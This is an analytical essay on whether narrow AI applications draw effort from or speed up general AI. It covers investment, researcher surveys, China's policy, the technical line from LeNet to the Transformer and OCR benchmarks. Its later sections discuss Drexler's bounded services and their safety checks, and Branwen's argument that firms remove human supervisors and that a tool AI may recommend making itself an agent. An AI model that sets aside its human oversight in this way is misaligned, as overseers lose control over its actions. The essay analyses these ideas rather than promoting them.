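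That was a reasonable forecast at the time, but it was wrong within a few years. In March 2025, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) put annual investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars and compared the resources involved to those of a dozen Manhattan Projects. Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI, so he has a reason to stress the scale of the effort, but the largest companies' budgets support the comparison. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now spend well over $300 billion a year on data centres, equipment and other long-term investments, enough for more than ten Manhattan Projects.

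Not all of this spending is for AGI. The same data centres host websites, store company records and run narrow systems, and much of their AI work is answering customers' questions with existing models. But even if only a tenth of the four companies' spending went towards developing more capable general-purpose models, it would pay for a Manhattan Project every year.

The companies' stated aims also changed. Several leading AI developers began with AGI as their goal. Aguirre notes that Meta and Microsoft, which built their businesses on other products, have since adopted much the same goal. In 2015, the head of Facebook's AI research did not want to discuss human-level intelligence. Less than ten years later the company, by then called Meta, said it planned to build AGI and release it openly.

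### Researchers and computers in different places

Researchers have not moved to general AI as completely as the money has. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 AI papers that appeared online between January 2020 and February 2024. They invited 99,516 of them to take a survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. In the AAAI survey, 67 percent of respondents worked at universities and 19 percent in corporate research. People chose whether to answer both surveys, so respondents may not represent the whole field, but the results suggest that a large part of it works outside the companies that build the biggest models.

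Universities cannot compete with those companies on computing power. According to AAAI, the leading models cost too much for academic groups to develop, and more researchers are joining companies because the hardware they need is easier to get there. Most researchers could therefore be working on something other than AGI, even though general-purpose models receive far more money and compute.

Money and compute are probably now a better guide to the risk from general AI than which field researchers work in. In 1985, a talented researcher who left general AI for expert systems took away a noticeable part of the effort. Today, a professor who spends the year on handwriting recognition doesn't change how many chips a company has in its data centre. The professor might have had an important idea about general AI, but the company can hire other people and keep training its model.

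Some researchers with narrow aims also support general-purpose AI directly. For example, a team that adapts a large language model to read hospital records pays the model's developer and helps it find new customers.

### What AI researchers say they want

The AAAI survey asked researchers directly about pursuing AGI. About a fifth of its 475 respondents were students, and a little over half came from North America. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 percent prioritized AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over "the direct pursuit of AGI", while 23 percent preferred the latter.

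This supports the claim that most AI researchers have harmless aims less than it first appears to, because the two answers are compatible. Someone trying to build AGI could sincerely want it to have an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and so could someone working on general-purpose assistants who doesn't care whether they become AGI. TechSpot reports that 70 percent of respondents also opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place, although 82 percent thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private organisations developed it.

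The percentages are also less precise than they look, because respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the figures on AGI may come from fewer than 475 people. People with strong views on AGI were probably more likely to answer the questions about it.

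Even if the result is accurate, the minority who want to pursue AGI directly could be large. If they made up 23 percent of the 165,226 authors that O'Donovan and colleagues identified, there would be about 38,000 of them, many more than a single project would need.

Researchers' opinions also have limited influence on where the money goes. In the same AAAI survey, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. They may be right, but companies have still spent enormous sums on scaling.

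Researchers disagree about speed too. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent favoured it. Those who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to want fast development and to think AI's benefits outweighed its risks. This link matters more than the average opinion, because people who believe AGI is coming are probably more likely to join the projects trying to build it.

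### China's policy of promoting applications

China comes closest to a national test of whether narrow AI draws people and money away from general AI. Its government announced an "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024 to spread AI through the economy, and the State Council, China's cabinet, published a detailed plan in August 2025. The plan covers science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

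Chinese companies did not lose interest in general-purpose models after the initiative began, although we would expect them to if promoting applications drew effort away from general AI. In January 2025, less than a year after the initiative began, DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose stated aim is AGI, released a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning. Aguirre lists DeepSeek among the general-purpose systems that match typical people on a wide variety of tasks.

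Promoting practical uses of AI is compatible with developing more general AI. An AI agent that handles a factory's orders or answers questions at a government office usually runs on a large language model. As a country uses more of these agents, its companies have more reason to improve the underlying models. The State Council's plan also calls for stronger basic models and more computing power.

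China may still have spent less on the race to AGI than it would have without the policy. This is hard to determine because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. If Chinese companies train smaller models than their American rivals, the reason could be either a shortage of chips or a preference for applications. China's example shows that a government can put practical uses first without steering its companies towards narrow AI, but it does not show that diversion never happens.

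### How narrow products helped to pay for general AI

Money can also flow from narrow work to general AI. This happened less in the early decades, because companies did not expect basic research to pay off soon enough. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of government-funded work, argues that industry could not have justified the research behind AI's later successes, and credits decades of federal funding. Narrow successes may still have helped sustain that funding. The overview promotes them, including a van that drove itself for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles from Washington to San Diego.

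By the 2000s, successful products were also giving their inventors the money and reputation to attempt more ambitious projects. Jeff Hawkins invented the PalmPilot, a pocket organiser that recognised handwritten letters. In 2005, newspapers across the United States reported that he had founded a company to build human-level AI using neuroscience. Kassan, who was sceptical of the whole enterprise, thought the story attracted so much attention because the PalmPilot had made Hawkins wealthy and respected. His success with a narrow product had given general AI some of the respectability it lacked.

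Large technology companies did the same on a much bigger scale. Nilsson's examples of how far AI had spread into daily life included Amazon's product recommendations, Google's driving directions and Microsoft's traffic predictions. All were narrow systems that helped make those companies' products more useful. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, now spend more on data centres than almost anyone else. Most of their income came from shops, advertising and software rather than from AI itself, but search engines and advertising systems have long relied on narrow AI to decide what to show people. Without those profits, the first large general-purpose models would have been much harder to pay for.

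Commercial pressure does not always favour specialised tools. Nilsson predicted in 2010 that the prospect of replacing expensive human workers would create a "strong and irresistible urge" to automate everything that people are paid to do. While general-purpose systems did not work, the same desire for profit led investors to fund OCR, expert systems and driving directions. Once language models began to do many different jobs, it led investors to fund those instead. Narrow successes probably did slow general AI for some decades, but they could do so only while investors saw nothing more general worth funding.

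## How methods made for narrow tasks became parts of general systems

Narrow projects provided methods as well as money for general AI. Important parts of the design of today's large language models come from programs built to read postal codes and translate news reports, and the original papers document most of the steps.

### Reading postal codes and cheques

In the 1980s, a program for reading handwriting usually had two parts. Engineers wrote the first part by hand to pick out features such as loops, corners and the ends of strokes. The second part learned from examples which features went with which character. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues explain in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) that most of the effort went into designing the features, which engineers had to do again for each new problem.

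Yann LeCun's team at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted the features to be learned too. They tried this in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser et al., 1989), using about 9,300 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They chose digits partly for their practical value and partly because reading them was "a relatively simple machine vision task" that still involved messy real images, so the narrow task also served as a test of a general method.

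Their network passes small filters over the picture. A filter is a grid of numbers called weights. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the value of the pixel under it and adds up the results. Here is a filter that responds to vertical strokes:

```
-1   2  -1
-1   2  -1
-1   2  -1
```

Suppose the filter slides along a strip three pixels high and six wide, where 1 means ink and 0 means blank paper. When a vertical stroke lies under the filter's middle column, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. When the stroke lies under a side column, the sum is −3. The sum is 0 on blank paper, and it is also 0 on solid ink because the weights in each row add up to 0.

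| Position of the stroke | Filter outputs, left to right | Average of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Column 2 | 6, −3, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0 |
| Column 3 | −3, 6, −3, 0 | 1.5, −1.5 |

The same nine weights find the stroke wherever it is, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a stroke looks like in each part of the picture. The last column of the table shows pooling, which replaces neighbouring outputs with a single number, here their average. The stroke has moved by one pixel, but the first average is still 1.5, so small differences in where people draw a stroke matter less. The real network averaged two-by-two blocks of outputs instead of pairs. Later layers apply more filters to the pooled outputs to combine strokes and corners into larger shapes. A network of this kind is called convolutional.

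Sharing filters also reduces the number of weights a network has to learn, so the network needs fewer training examples. The Buffalo network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights.

The weights come from a procedure called backpropagation. The network reads a digit and produces ten scores, one for each possible answer. The training program measures how far these are from the right answer, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts every weight:

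new weight = old weight − learning rate × (change in error per unit of weight)

If the error rises by 0.2 per unit of weight and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.02. A filter applies each weight at many positions, so the program adds up the weight's effects on the error at all of them before changing it. The procedure assumes that nearby pixels are related, but only the pictures and labels are specific to digits.

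After about three days of training on a workstation, the network misread 3.4 percent of the test digits. A wrong postal code is worse than an unread one, so the team let the program refuse unclear digits. Refusing 9 percent of the handwritten digits lowered the error rate to 1 percent, but this figure slightly understates the error because the team used the test digits to set the cut-offs.

By 1998 the group had a larger network, LeNet-5, with 60,000 weights. LeCun and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of digits written by census employees and high-school students, and MNIST became a standard test for the field. LeNet-5 misread 0.95 percent of the digits, or 0.8 percent when the team added distorted copies of the training images. A combination of three smaller networks misread 0.7 percent. The simplest method they tried, which adds up weighted pixels, misread 12 percent.

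LeNet-5 also became part of a commercial cheque reader. Banks considered such a machine worth buying if it could read half of all cheques with an error rate below 1 percent. On 646 printed business cheques, the new system read 82 percent correctly, misread 1 percent and passed the other 17 percent to people. Its predecessor had read 68 percent correctly. American banks began using the new system in June 1996. The paper gives its workload as millions of cheques a day in one passage and millions a month in another. Either figure makes it one of the most widely used neural networks of its time.

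### From digits to photographs

Neural networks fell out of favour with many researchers in the late 1990s, but some people who worked on documents kept improving them. Their main problem was speed. At Microsoft, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard complained in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) that training a handwriting recogniser took weeks. They turned to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw the images in video games by doing many small calculations at once. Consumer demand had made good cards cheap, at $200 to $500. A GPU trained their network for recognising digits up to 3.3 times as fast as an ordinary processor. They named OCR and handwriting recognition as "prime target applications".

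*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* describes how to apply a convolutional network's filters by multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers), which computers do very efficiently. Using this method with a GPU made convolutional networks for reading characters run 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast.

The gains soon became much larger. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used a graphics card to train a network with 12 million weights about 40 times as fast as they could have without one. The network misread only 35 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits. A Swiss project called "Intelligent Fill in Form" partly funded the work. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a speed-up of more than 50 times.

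Graphics processors (GPUs) made it practical to train convolutional networks on larger pictures. Scherer, Schulz and Behnke noted in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors* that these networks were already among the best methods for small images such as handwritten characters, but took far too long to train on detailed photographs. Their GPU version was about a hundred times as fast. By 2011, Ciresan, Meier and colleagues had used the same kind of network to get the best published results on handwritten digits and on two collections of object pictures, as reported in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*.

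In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained AlexNet on 1.2 million photographs to recognise a thousand kinds of object. Like LeNet-5, it used shared filters, pooling and backpropagation, but it had a thousand times as many weights. Training took about a week on two graphics cards made for gamers. Its five best guesses all missed the right answer for 15 percent of the test photographs, compared with 26 percent for the best rival. Technology companies began hiring many neural network researchers, and deep learning became the main approach to AI within a few years.

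### From translation to language models

Sutskever was soon working on translation at Google. Older translation software consisted of many small parts that engineers tuned separately. Around 2014, several teams replaced these parts with a single network in two halves. The encoder turned the source sentence into a list of numbers, and the decoder used this list to write the translation one word at a time.

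Most early neural translation systems encoded a sentence as a list of numbers, and the list had the same length however long the sentence was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that long sentences did not fit (*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, 2014). In one of their examples, an English sentence describes a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker". The French translation from one such system began well but ended by basing the right on "son état de santé", his state of health.

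Their solution, attention, lets the decoder use every source word each time it writes a new one. The network scores each source word for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the lists of numbers that represent the words. If it is translating "the" in "the man sleeps" and the three words score 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The weight on "man" helps because the French word for "the" depends on the noun that follows, as in *l'homme*.

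Translation researchers measure quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100. Attention raised the network's score on English to French from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. The older kind of software still scored 33.3, largely because the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. The network scored slightly higher than the older software on sentences that contained only words in its vocabulary. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reported that attention added 2.8 points on English to German.

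Translation was a good task for developing such methods because researchers could easily compare results. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes standard tests for AI hardware and software, notes that data sets and publications were more common for translation than for other tasks involving sequences. One standard data set contained about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences.

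These networks still had a speed problem. They were recurrent, which means that they processed words in order and had to finish each step before starting the next, so a GPU could not work on a whole sentence at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and relied on attention instead. They named their network the Transformer. Its central formula is:

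Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Every word has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value, and the matrices Q, K and V hold these lists for all the words. Multiplying Q by K turned on its side (shown by the small T) compares every query with every key and gives the scores. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from becoming too large. Softmax turns the scores for each query into weights that add up to 1, and these weights set how much each value contributes to the average. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well.

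The Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points better than any earlier system, after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. It also uses residual connections, shortcuts that add each layer's input to its output, which other researchers had introduced in a network for recognising images.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer beyond translation by training one to analyse the grammar of English sentences. With little adjustment, it did better than all but one of the earlier systems. They also planned to use the Transformer on images, audio and video.

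The decoder, one half of the original Transformer, already predicted the next word. It wrote a translation using the source sentence and the words it had written so far, and during training it had no access to later words. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) dropped the encoder and kept the decoder to condense very long collections of source documents into encyclopedia articles. Two of them, Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser, had also worked on the original Transformer.

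A few months later OpenAI used the same design for GPT-1, described in a paper that Sutskever co-wrote. According to *GPT-1*, an online guide, the model had 117 million weights and learned to predict the next word in about 800 million words of books, mostly fiction. OpenAI then trained it further on labelled examples of particular tasks. Another guide, *GPT-1 Decoder Language Model*, explains that developers no longer had to build a different network for each task, because they could rearrange the input and add one simple layer at the end.

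GPT-2 followed in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. The steps from the translation software of 2014 were each fairly small, but within six years they had led to a general-purpose system.

### Why predicting the next word taught so many abilities

Predicting the next word correctly requires broader knowledge than reading digits, although the two tasks seem equally narrow because in both the network picks one answer from a fixed list.

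In the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", a model that had learned only grammar might give "Warsaw" a probability of 1 percent, since many other words could follow "in". A model that had also learned where she was born might give it 90 percent. The usual training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, so the first model's penalty is 4.6 and the second's is 0.1. Backpropagation therefore favours weights that store the fact.

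The same applies to everything else that people write down. Being able to add helps a model predict the last number in a worked sum. Tracking what the earlier lines of a computer program do helps it predict the next line, and being able to translate helps it predict the French half of a bilingual web page. A network trained on MNIST, by contrast, can improve very little once it can tell ten digits apart.

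So the breadth came from the training text. The translation decoders of 2014 also predicted words, but they were trained on parliamentary debates, United Nations documents and news, always with a source sentence to translate. This did not require them to learn programming. Bahdanau and colleagues mentioned that it might be possible to train part of their network on much larger amounts of ordinary text first. They did not try it, but OpenAI did something close to it four years later.

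This argument shows why training rewards general abilities, but not that a network will acquire them. It could memorise common phrases and improve no further. Small models do learn mostly grammar and common phrases, and researchers had to experiment with much larger ones to find out how many abilities would appear. Developers also had to train the models further before they reliably followed instructions.

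### What face recognition borrowed and passed on

Face recognition researchers borrowed more methods from other fields than they contributed. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues listed work on faces and signature checking among the uses of convolutional networks. To check signatures, researchers at Bell Laboratories had passed two examples through identical copies of a network and compared the outputs. LeCun and others applied the same idea to pairs of faces in 2005.

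Facebook's DeepFace (2014) used the same kind of deep network as AlexNet, which had appeared two years earlier. Yaniv Taigman and colleagues trained it on 4.4 million photographs of about 4,000 people. On a standard test, it could tell whether two photographs showed the same person with 97.35 percent accuracy, almost as well as people could. Before a photograph reached the network, hand-designed software used a three-dimensional model to turn the face towards the camera. This put the eyes and mouth in roughly the same places every time, so several layers used separate filters for each part of the face. Those layers gave up the sharing of filters across the image that had kept the number of parameters in LeCun's network small.

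Google's FaceNet (2015) did without the three-dimensional model. Its list of numbers for each face, known as an embedding, had 128 entries. Florian Schroff and colleagues trained it on groups of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, with this penalty:

penalty = max(0, distance² to the same person − distance² to the other person + 0.2)

If the squared distance is 0.5 between the matching faces and 0.6 to the non-matching face, the penalty is 0.1, and training moves the matching faces closer together and the non-matching face further away. If the distances are 0.4 and 0.7, the penalty is zero. FaceNet reached 99.63 percent accuracy on the same test as DeepFace. It could also compare people who were not in its training data, because it had learned how to place faces in general rather than a list of names.

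This way of training spread to other kinds of data. Sentence-BERT, a 2019 method for finding sentences with similar meanings, also trained on groups of three examples. In 2016, Kihyuk Sohn used many wrong matches at once instead of one and tested the result partly on faces. OpenAI used a version of Sohn's method in 2021 for CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their captions to give matching pairs similar embeddings. Many general-purpose models that accept pictures have since relied on CLIP or a similar model.

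But embeddings had other sources too. In the early 2000s, language researchers were already using learned lists of numbers to represent words, and Sohn tested his method on images of birds, flowers and cars as well as faces. General systems would almost certainly have embeddings even if nobody had tried to recognise faces.

### Methods that did not transfer

Many successful techniques never spread beyond their original tasks. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a fast face detector, which finds the faces in a picture without identifying them. They designed its features by hand to compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, because the eyes, for instance, are usually darker than the cheeks below them. A learning procedure selected about 6,000 of these features and arranged them in stages, so that the program could discard most of a picture after a few checks. Digital cameras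 used detectors of this kind for years, but the detectors' features are of little use for understanding text or writing a computer program.

Rule-based character readers were even more specialised. A rule might classify any closed loop above a straight tail as a 9. It would fail when someone left the loop open, and engineers would have to write new rules for Chinese.

The cheque reader combined a convolutional network with several other methods. To separate touching digits, it drew imaginary lines down from the top of the image that followed the edge of any ink they met. It also used rules to find the amount on the cheque and a grammar to define valid sums of money. All of these methods helped the banks, but only the convolutional network became a model for later general systems.

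Learning from examples was not enough for a method to spread. Support vector machines, the main rival to neural networks at the time, also learned from examples, and the best of them matched LeNet-5's 0.8 percent error rate on MNIST. But when Steinkraus and colleagues looked for methods to run on graphics cards, they ruled out support vector machines because they needed to fetch too much from memory. They also ruled out boosting, the learning procedure in the Viola and Jones detector. Recurrent translation networks later had a similar problem because they could not process a whole sentence at once.

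The methods that spread from narrow tasks to general systems learned directly from raw pictures or text, kept improving with more data, and made good use of parallel chips. A system's performance on a narrow task doesn't show whether its method has these properties, so it is hard to tell in advance which narrow projects will contribute to general AI. In 1998, for example, a bank comparing two cheque readers with the same error rate had no reason to care which learning method each one used.

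### Whether narrow and general AI differ in kind

Tomasik once thought that narrow AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks" and that neural networks were a more elaborate form of ordinary statistics. This view changed after Tomasik learned that the brain's individual processes also look simple up close, and that an animal's intelligence comes from combining a great many of them. Tomasik concluded that narrow AI differs from brains in degree, not in kind, and that general AI could come from a lot of narrow work if people combined the parts in the right ways.

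The graduate researcher in Motherboard, who worked on language, saw narrow and general AI as separate avenues of research. The researcher had just spent a week failing to stop a program from mishandling sentences with the word "and". A network that could tell Jeeps from golf carts could not work out which would carry more cargo. The researcher thought joining several narrow systems would not help, because what each one learned was useless for anything else.

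Both were partly right. The researcher was right about finished systems. Nobody made GPT-3 by connecting a translator to a digit reader, and LeNet-5's weights would be useless to GPT-3. So Tomasik's idea of stitching parts together doesn't describe what happened very well, although developers do sometimes join an image network such as CLIP to a language model.

Developers built general systems by taking a design that worked on one narrow task and retraining it on much broader data. The article appeared in late 2015, a year after Bahdanau and colleagues had published the attention mechanism and less than two years before the Transformer. It said that deep learning might eventually lead to systems that could apply what they learned in one area to another, but described the field as only just starting to work toward them. Such systems arrived much sooner than that suggested.

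### Would general AI have come much later otherwise?

Nobody can rerun history without OCR or machine translation, but the technical record gives some idea of how replaceable they were.

Most of the basic ideas had more than one source. Studies of the cat's visual system inspired the use of local filters, and Kunihiko Fukushima combined filters with pooling in 1979. The mathematics behind backpropagation had appeared in control theory in the early 1960s. Speech researchers used networks that shared weights across time, as LeCun's shared them across a picture. Speech recognition might well have led to something similar even if nobody had wanted to read postal codes.

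Graphics cards would have improved too, because gamers were paying for them. Cireşan and colleagues broke the MNIST record with what they called an "ancient algorithm" and suggested that hardware progress might matter more than software progress. They estimated that the computing power a euro could buy had grown between 100 and 1,000 times per decade. Tomasik also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, who said he had never seen a huge difference between one reasonable choice of network design and another.

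The Transformer allows a rough check on this. On English-to-German translation, the smaller version scored 27.3 after about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ calculations. A convolutional model scored 25.2 with about three times as many, and several such models combined scored 26.4 with about 23 times as many. At the rate Cireşan and colleagues gave, cheaper hardware would make up for a threefold difference in about two years and a 23-fold difference in five to seven. These estimates are probably too low, since the convolutional models still scored worse and chips have improved more slowly since then. But the delay could have been shorter if companies had spent more or someone else had invented the Transformer a little later.

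Other evidence suggests that the applications mattered more. They gave companies a reason to fund neural network research when it was unfashionable, and gave researchers shared tests that made progress easy to see. They also exposed specific faults. Bahdanau and colleagues developed attention because translations of long sentences were poor, and a team not working on translation might not have noticed the problem for years.

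Face recognition probably made little difference to when general systems arrived, since it mostly used methods from elsewhere. Without OCR or translation, general systems might have arrived a few years later. Without any narrow applications, they could easily have arrived more than a decade later, because hardly anyone would have had a commercial reason to develop neural networks. These are guesses, and the first is safer than the other two.

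If this is roughly right, narrow work brought general AI closer and left less time to make it safe. But a small number of research teams developed the methods, while the thousands of organisations that bought cheque readers and face recognition cameras mostly contributed money. A company that adapts an existing OCR program to read invoices is unlikely to contribute new methods to general AI, but a team that finds a much cheaper way to train the same program might contribute a great deal, even if it only wants to read invoices.

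## Whether specialised systems remove the demand for general ones

Narrow work might also lower the risk from general AI by removing the demand for it. A bank that already has good programs for reading cheques, detecting fraud and translating may see no point in paying for one system that does all three. If most customers made the same judgement, AGI projects would struggle to raise money, even if many talented people wanted to join them.

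### Many bounded services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest version of this idea. It starts from the observation that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, but customers as a group keep wanting new services, so somebody has to be able to develop new abilities on request. Drexler answers that developing an AI system is also a service, and that it breaks down into tasks that people can automate one at a time.

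Suppose a hospital wants a program to read a new kind of scan. One service interprets the request and asks for clarification, another proposes a design, and others train the program, test it and monitor it in use. The finished program reads scans, but it doesn't contain the services that developed it, and it doesn't change itself. If the development services could meet any request of this kind, the whole collection could do everything an AGI could. Drexler called such a collection "comprehensive AI services" and wrote that "comprehensive" meant effectively the same as "general" in AGI.

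His main example of how a service could have very broad knowledge and still do only one thing was translation. A translation program might benefit from knowing more psychology, history and chemistry than any person does, but its job is still to turn one text into another and then stop. Training it for efficiency as well as quality would discourage any computation that didn't help with translating.

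This arrangement has safety advantages because developers could limit the information each system receives, test the parts separately, keep them fixed after testing and have competing systems check each other's work. These measures are harder to apply to a single agent that rewrites itself. Drexler also saw no practical reason to build such an agent, since the services could already do whatever its owner wanted.

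This is a good argument against one kind of AGI, but it doesn't show that narrow tools make general AI unnecessary. By "AGI" Drexler meant a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. In the usual sense, a complete set of services is an AGI made up of many programs. It might be much less likely to pursue goals of its own, but people could still misuse it, as he acknowledged. He also expected the services to make self-modifying agents easier to build, and thought that because so many people wanted AGI, someone would probably build it "unless actively prevented". So even on his account, weak commercial demand would not stop a small group that wanted an AGI for other reasons.

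### The argument from performance

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, whose team built the digit reader at Bell Laboratories. The paper argues that even human intelligence is specialised, and that people think they are general only because they cannot see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, would lose to programs that are no longer hard to write.

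The case for specialised machines rests partly on limited resources. A system that uses all its computing power on one task should do better at it than a system that divides the same power among many. Training on several tasks can also make a model worse at each of them if the tasks require conflicting changes to its weights, a problem known as negative transfer. Some proponents of specialised machines doubt that one AI will ever be the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

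Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which roughly states that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is true but not very relevant, because the problems people care about are a tiny, closely related subset. Translating, summarising and programming have enough in common that training on ordinary text helps with all three. Negative transfer is the better argument, since developers can measure it, but they can also deal with it inside a general model by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues count this in favour of specialisation, but the customer still buys one product, so commercially it favours the general model.

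Their own goal is AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people can't. This poses nearly the same risk as AGI. A system that could learn in a week how to design a biological weapon would be about as worrying as one that already knew how.

### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not stay content with systems that only give advice. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested that advanced AI could be a tool that, like Google Maps, calculates the best action and shows it to a person. An agent would also carry out the action.

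One of Branwen's reasons is economic. If a trading program and its human supervisor each take one second per decision, making the program infinitely fast only doubles the speed of the process. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to automating AI research. The better the software becomes, the more the firm gains by removing the supervisor. Something similar happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, sometimes just clicking on the wrong square.

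Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, run experiments and look things up. It can also work as a tool by declining to act, so with enough experience it should never do worse than one. The post *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool AI asked for the best plan might well recommend using itself as an agent, because it may be its owner's most capable resource.

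These are arguments about autonomy, though, and a system can be autonomous without being general. Trading programs act on their own thousands of times a second, but they can only buy and sell. In 2012 faulty software lost Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, but it could not have done anything except trade. Letting a program pick its own training examples is also a kind of action, and rarely a dangerous one. The claim that agents learn better looks weaker now, because language models got most of their abilities from predicting fixed collections of text, without acting on anything.

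The economic argument has held up better. Developers quickly turned language models into agents that write software and use websites. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to customer demand.

Demand for autonomous systems becomes demand for general ones when the person being replaced handles unusual cases. A narrow program can replace a supervisor who only confirms trades, but replacing one who also deals with power cuts, angry clients and new regulations takes a much more flexible system.

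### Why automating easy work can make flexibility more valuable

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that the spread of narrow AI across the economy strengthens the incentive to develop AGI. Narrow AI often needs major changes, or a complete redesign, before it can do a new task, so a system that could learn many tasks without such changes would make automation cheaper. As narrow systems take over more work, the jobs left to automate are those that need adaptability, and these make up a growing share of the economy.

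Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 10 of which need flexibility. A general system can halve those 10 hours but is no use for the routine work.

| | Hours without the general system | Hours with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before narrow tools | 100 | 95 | 5% |
| After narrow tools remove the 90 routine hours | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The percentage of time saved is ten times as high in the second row, but the general system saves five hours in both. Someone who needs the job done once should therefore pay no more for the general system after buying the narrow tools than before. The incentive grows only if cheaper work leads people to order more of it. A firm with 1,000 hours of labour can do 10 jobs without any AI, or about 10.5 with the general system alone. With the narrow tools it can do 100 jobs, and adding the general system raises that to 200. The narrow tools make the general system far more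 valuable to the firm if it can find customers for all those jobs, but if it only ever has customers for 10, the general system saves 50 hours with or without the narrow tools.

Demand usually rises when something becomes much cheaper, though not always by that much. If the number of jobs tripled, the general system would save three times as many hours. So Sotala and Yampolskiy are probably right about the direction of the effect, but the jump from 5 to 50 percent exaggerates its size.

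The example also assumes that the general system is useless for routine work. If it could halve all 100 hours, it would save 50 hours per job without the narrow tools and only 5 with them. The narrow tools would cut its value per job by nine tenths, so the number of jobs would have to grow tenfold to make up for it. Good narrow tools can therefore raise or lower the demand for general AI, depending on whether a general system can do the routine work too, and at what price.

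### Reading documents

OCR is a good test case because developers have been improving specialised OCR systems for decades. Its modern version, document parsing, requires a system to recover tables, formulas and the order of the text as well as the words.

OmniDocBench v1.6, a standard test of document reading, has 1,651 pages and gives an average score out of 100 for text, formulas and tables. In *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) describe OvisOCR3, a specialised model from Alibaba that has 0.8 billion weights and scored 96.74. According to *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's specialised system scored 96.83 and another, TeleOCR, scored 96.87. The best general-purpose models in Alibaba's comparison scored 93.70, and one of them has 30 billion weights, almost forty times as many as OvisOCR3.

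Specialised models clearly win on this test, but it suits them. *FinixDoc* (2026) notes that its pages are relatively clean and that its tasks closely match what specialised software already does well. Alibaba's results on harder material look quite different:

| Test | Best general-purpose model | OvisOCR3 | Best other specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench v1.6: varied standard pages | 93.7 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
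| PureDocBench: clean, degraded and photographed pages | 80.6 | 82.3 | 75.6 |
| MDPBench: 17 groups of languages | 86.4 | 88.8 | 83.3 |
| CrossTabBench: spotting tables that continue on the next page | 94.5 | 97.1 | 59.1 |

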